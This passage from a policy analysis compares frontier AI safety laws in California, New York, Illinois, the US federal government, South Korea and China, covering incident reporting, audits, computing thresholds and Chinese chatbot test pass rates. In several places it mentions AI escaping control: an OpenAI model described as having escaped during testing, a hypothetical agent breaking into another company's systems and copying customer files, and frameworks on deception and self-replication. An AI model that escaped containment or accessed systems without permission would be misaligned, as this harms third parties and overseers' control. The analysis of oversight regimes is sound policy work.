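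California's biggest case so far seems to rely on law much older than SB 53. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had used "a flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models it knew to be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, but mentions no claim under SB 53.

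If the complaint contains none, California has gone back to open-ended duties a year after choosing not to write one for AI. Those duties let the state argue that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, regardless of what the company promised in its framework. But they have the usual drawbacks. Bonta sued only after an attack had supplied the evidence, and his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, so the state still knows much less than the company does.

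### New York's RAISE Act before and after the amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators rewrite it. She said in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

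| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Have reasonable safeguards, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees developers | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
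| Who can add detail | Courts, case by case | The new office, by regulation |

The earlier penalties come from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* and the later ones from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the framework that New York now requires is identical to California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, which gives developers 15 days to report most of them.

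Hochul objected that New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases lacked detail, and the amendments addressed this by removing the ban. But they also created an office that could have supplied the detail. If New York had kept the ban and let the office explain it in regulations, the result would have been close to Britain's workplace safety law.

The office can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That wording sets no deadline. The office's parent department, which regulates banks and insurers, used a similar power in 2017 to issue a cybersecurity regulation for them. That regulation includes specific measures, such as requiring more than a password for some kinds of access.

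The office could probably require every framework to include numerical thresholds and the length of each test. Company A would then have to publish its 95% pass mark and defend it. The office would find it much harder to order the company to lower the mark, because the amended Act no longer prohibits releasing a dangerous model, and a regulation that implements a law cannot easily add a prohibition that legislators removed.

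### What Illinois's auditors will measure

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it copies the California and New York laws, except that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

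Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards written by an independent board. Illinois's frontier AI auditors have no equivalent standards. They have the company's own promises and the Act's list of topics for a framework, which includes risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, as summarised on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page.

With those, an auditor could establish that Company B's framework covers every topic but that its promised 20-day trial lasted only 12 days. Company A would get a clean report because it gave the afternoon's quiz it had promised. A customer who saw only that Company A had passed an independent safety audit might well conclude that its model was safer.

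Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This move is worthwhile because a company is less likely to skip a test if it knows an outsider will read its test logs. But audits also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, since an auditor can show that a company broke a promise to test for 20 days much more easily than a promise to test "appropriately". The FTC's order to LabMD failed in court because of similarly vague wording. Auditors could discourage such promises by reporting that they are too vague to check. That would embarrass the company only if the report became public, so the effect depends largely on the Act's rules about publishing audit results.

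| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | Developers, with guidance from a state board | Developers | Developers; a state office may add rules | Developers |
| By when? | First state regulations due in January 2027 | Frameworks due since January 2026 | Frameworks due from January 2027; no date for rules | Frameworks due from January 2028 |
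| What applies in the meantime? | The duty of reasonable care | Older laws, such as those on negligence and nuisance | The same | The same |
| What force does the detail have? | Guidance would not have been mandatory | A framework binds the developer until it changes it | The same; the office's rules would bind everyone covered | A framework binds the developer until it changes it |
| Who checks? | Outside auditors and the attorney general | The attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | Independent auditors, the state emergency agency and the attorney general |

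### California's private verifiers

California passed two laws in September 2026 that could help produce the missing technical standards for safety. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The auditor standards cover conduct, such as whether an auditor has a financial interest in the company it audits, but not how safe a model has to be.

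SB 813 goes further by creating a voluntary scheme under which the Government Operations Agency oversees "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, says that these organizations will need appropriate expertise and that the law takes effect on 1 January. A California Assembly committee called them "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. To do that, a verifier needs its own view of what counts as good testing. It could tell Company A that an afternoon's quiz is inadequate even though SB 53 permits it.

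Company A does not have to seek a certificate, however. If it wants one for its customers, it may be able to choose the least demanding verifier, much as banks before the financial crisis could take a security to whichever agency would rate it highest. The scheme will work better if the state withdraws approval from lenient verifiers, but officials would need their own standard to identify them. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* shows that an earlier version of the bill had a California AI Standards and Safety Commission in its title. The law as signed gives the job to an existing agency instead.

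### Federal standards work

The "national standards" that California's law mentions would most naturally come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. In October 2026, NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or testing. Under these practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

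A developer can ignore these practices without breaking federal law, but state law may give them some force. A company covered by SB 53 can now cite a national document in its framework, and if it promises to follow the practices, it must do so. New York's office can also accept federal guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk.

NIST also plans to update its main guidance on responding to incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or cause unintended harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. All of this work concerns what to do when something goes wrong, so it would not help a state decide whether Company A's pass mark is too high.

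The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models may come closer to addressing that question. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An unpublished framework might influence what developers do, but state officials, auditors and the public cannot compare anyone's tests with it.

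### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could pre-empt all of these state laws by passing a federal law that displaces them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve a result similar to the ban through an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

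None of the administration's measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Political pressure has had more effect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that a Republican bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and that the bill died there after passing a House committee without dissent.

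In Congress, the leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main things the California, New York and Illinois laws regulate. In return, the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments nationwide. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the three state laws gives an official that power.

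The November 2026 elections changed the bill's direction. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

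The new majority cannot pass the bill by itself. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. The executive order also stays in force.

Industry argues for pre-emption on the grounds that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a poor objection to these three laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, though it may be a fair one to state AI laws in general. The three laws are also so similar that one framework could satisfy all of them. On the other side, Doug Fiefia, who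 wrote the Utah bill, objected to proposals that would freeze state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

Trahan's approach would require someone to decide which state laws are more protective. Numerical requirements are easy to compare, since a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one. The comparison would be much harder if a state revived the duty of reasonable care. A developer could argue that a federal law with annual audits already protects people better than a vague duty without them, while the state could answer that only its duty covers a company with a weak framework. Unless Congress wrote a test for comparing the two, a court would have to decide, and until then developers would not know whether the state's duty bound them.

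## South Korea and China: safety duties detailed by government bodies

In South Korea and China, government bodies write the details of AI safety duties, whereas American states leave most of the details to developers and the EU relies on private standards bodies for its high-risk rules. South Korean officials have chosen a computing threshold and drafted deadlines for reporting accidents. Chinese officials have specified how many test questions a chatbot must answer acceptably before it is released to the public.

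### South Korea's Article 32 and its decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, which Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises in English, sets the safety duty for the largest models. A company has to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Like the EU's Article 55, Article 32 does not specify how much risk may remain. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* notes that the article leaves the method of compliance to the minister.

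| Document | Status | Legal force | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential decree | In force since 22 January 2026 | Binding | Which AI the duty covers |
| Ministry guidelines | Published on 22 January 2026 | None | How a company could find, assess and reduce risks |
| Ministry notice on Article 32 | Draft in August 2026 | Binding once issued | How to count computing power and report incidents |

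Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026) describes the guidelines, which the ministry released on the day the Act took effect. Korean companies were better off than European companies still waiting for high-risk standards, but they had no time to prepare. The technology trade group CCIA (2025) complained in October 2025 that companies would see the final decree and 400 pages of guidelines only weeks before they had to comply, and asked the ministry not to enforce the provisions for at least six months.

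Others thought the draft decree was too lenient on companies. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea called for changes on 21 December, and civil-society groups backed it in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*. Three days later, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines temporarily.

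### Which models the duty reaches

*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that the decree applies the duty only to AI that meets three conditions. Training must have used at least 10²⁶ operations, the AI must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of widespread and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The computing threshold is the same as California's.

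Shortly after the Act took effect, vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said that no AI trained with about 10²⁶ operations existed yet. In ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026), he described the duty as a precaution against the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI. He was probably wrong that no such AI existed, because the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated in June 2025 that xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, more than four times the 10²⁶ threshold.

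A model of that size meets the first condition, the only precise one, but officials still have to judge whether it meets the other two. A ministry that regards the duty as a precaution against superintelligence could decide that no current model meets them, in which case the duty would not yet apply to anyone.

Even the computing threshold needs interpretation. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, says the draft notice counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A company whose "substantial modification" brings a model within the duty's scope takes on all the obligations.

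Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a second company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ (invented figures). If the modification is substantial and the AI meets the other two conditions, the second company has to assess risks from the original training. The original developer has no duty under Article 32 because its model was below the threshold.

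The draft also lets companies leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. If half of the fine-tuning computation went to failed experiments, the total drops to 9.5 × 10²⁵ and neither company has the duty. BSA objects that the draft defines neither use of "substantial". The objection is fair, since the definitions could decide which company has the duty, or whether either does.

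### A suspended fine of 30 million won

A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, according to *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예* (민, 곽 and 조, 2026). California's maximum fine is about 50 times as high. The Korean fine would be negligible for a company training a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the company can avoid it by obeying the order.

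For at least the first year, the ministry will impose fines and open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). The EU postponed its high-risk duties, but South Korea kept its duty in force and suspended most of the enforcement, so Korean developers are still bound by it in 2026. Without routine investigations, the ministry will have to rely largely on what developers choose to tell it, and it will usually step in only after someone has been hurt.

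### What the draft notice adds and leaves open

The draft notice is more exact about accidents. A company must report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that first report, and explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a recurrence within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours for the first report.

The draft defines an incident as an actual violation of someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or serious harm to public safety, caused by an AI malfunction or something similar. BSA points out that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy and property. So if an AI agent broke into another company's computers and copied its customers' files, the developer might have to report it, even if nobody was injured. California's narrower definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

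BSA worries that companies will have to report trivial errors, and might assess fewer risks to avoid reporting them. It also says the draft doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or when it confirms one. BSA wants them to start at confirmation, but then a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. A short first report based on reasonable suspicion, which the company could correct later, would be safer.

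The notice would still leave the acceptable level of risk open, although the draft defines risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be, which improves on most companies' own safety frameworks. BSA would surely have objected to a numerical limit, but it mentions none in its seven pages of comments.

Parts of Article 32 may also change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to review the Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether computing power is still the right test. BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until the review ends. A delay would save companies from preparing twice, but it would also prolong the interim period, with no set end date. The ministry may have issued the notice since then.

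Between 22 June and 3 August, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One bill would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

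Ten months after the Act took effect, 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported complaints that it was still unclear who owed which duties and who would be liable if an AI acting on its own caused an accident. Government drafters produced the documents quickly but left many of the hard questions unanswered.

### China's numerical tests for chatbots

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The rules took effect that August and apply to services offered to the public in China. Companies must take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their training data, prevent discrimination and make their chatbots' answers more accurate. They must also uphold "core socialist values", which rules out content such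 as calls to overthrow the government.

A draft that April would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Nobody could guarantee that for billions of web pages, so the agencies replaced the requirement with an open-ended duty.

In February 2024, about six months after the measures took effect, the state cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied the detail in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Companies take part in TC260's work, but the committee answers to the government. A national standard with largely the same numerical tests, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

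Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. The risks include political offences, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy, violations of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company first samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, while software checks at least 10% of it.

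The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some on sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history.

Suppose a company with 10 million training items tests a new chatbot (the company and its results are invented).

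| Test | Minimum sample | Required result | Company's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,880 acceptable (97%) | Pass |
| Training data checked by software | 1 million items | At least 98% acceptable | 985,000 acceptable (98.5%) | Pass |
| Chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 930 acceptable (93%) | Pass |
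| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it refuses too many questions it should answer. Without the last test, a company could get a perfect score for refusals with a chatbot that refused everything. To pass, the company now has to make its chatbot answer at least nine more of the 300 questions without also answering too many that it should refuse.

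A sample of 300 is rather small for this purpose. A chatbot that refuses 6% of legitimate questions overall should fail, but it would refuse 15 or fewer in a random sample a little more than a quarter of the time. A company that could keep drawing new samples would probably pass after a few attempts.

The percentages are also less objective than they look. A score of 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000 depends on a reviewer's judgment of each answer, and one of the listed risks is damaging the national image. A truthful answer about a political scandal might fail on that ground, so a high score may reflect obedience to censorship as well as safety.

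### How filing makes a voluntary standard binding

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so Chinese law does not generally require companies to follow it. But Article 17 of the *Interim Measures* requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most public chatbots, to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator.

Under the 2024 document, companies were to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed and submit the results. A company that declined would have trouble completing its filing and could not lawfully launch its chatbot. Because a Chinese company needs the regulator's acceptance before it launches, the recommended tests work much like a binding rule. European companies have more choice under harmonised standards.

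Filing began before TC260 had published its tests, so officials initially had to judge services against the broad duties. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public in August 2023, six months before the tests were published. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing the models with batches of questions, rather than relying only on the companies' scores. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first review for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the company had asked its peers what to do. The official tests make it harder for companies to pass by redrawing samples, but they also mean that a company can meet every published number and still have to guess what the regulator wants.

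| Question | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | The government by decree, and the science ministry by notice | A state standards committee, with companies taking part |
| By when? | The decree came with the Act; the notice was still a draft in August 2026 | No deadline; the first tests came after six months |
| What applies in the meantime? | Article 32, the decree and non-binding guidelines, with most enforcement suspended | The broad duties and the regulator's review of each service |
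| What force does the detail have? | The decree binds, as would the notice; guidelines do not | Voluntary on paper, but companies need it for filing |
| Who checks? | The science ministry, mainly from companies' reports | The internet regulator, before launch |

### China's guidance on misuse and loss of control

The 2024 document also asked companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It gave no question bank or pass rate for any of these dangers, and most of its numbers concerned content that reviewers can sort and count.

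TC260 and China's national cyber emergency centre went further in September 2025 with version 2.0 of their *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warns that people could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI could escape human control. It recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions. The framework is non-binding guidance.

The most detailed Chinese work on these dangers comes from the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and self-replication, and reported that none had crossed a red line. In February 2026 it published further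 tests, including ones on deception and uncontrolled AI research. These documents do not bind other developers either.

Under an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the state will strengthen its monitoring of AI risks and its safety supervision. This gives regulators a mandate to do more but does not require developers to run any particular test.

TC260 could turn some of this guidance into tests, and the regulator could then require every company that files to submit the results. The chatbot pass rates would be a poor basis for these tests, because a 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but someone trying to build a weapon can ask again until the chatbot answers. The filing requirement would also miss some of the most dangerous models, because the *Interim Measures* exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. For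 example, a Chinese developer whose model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did, would not have had to file.
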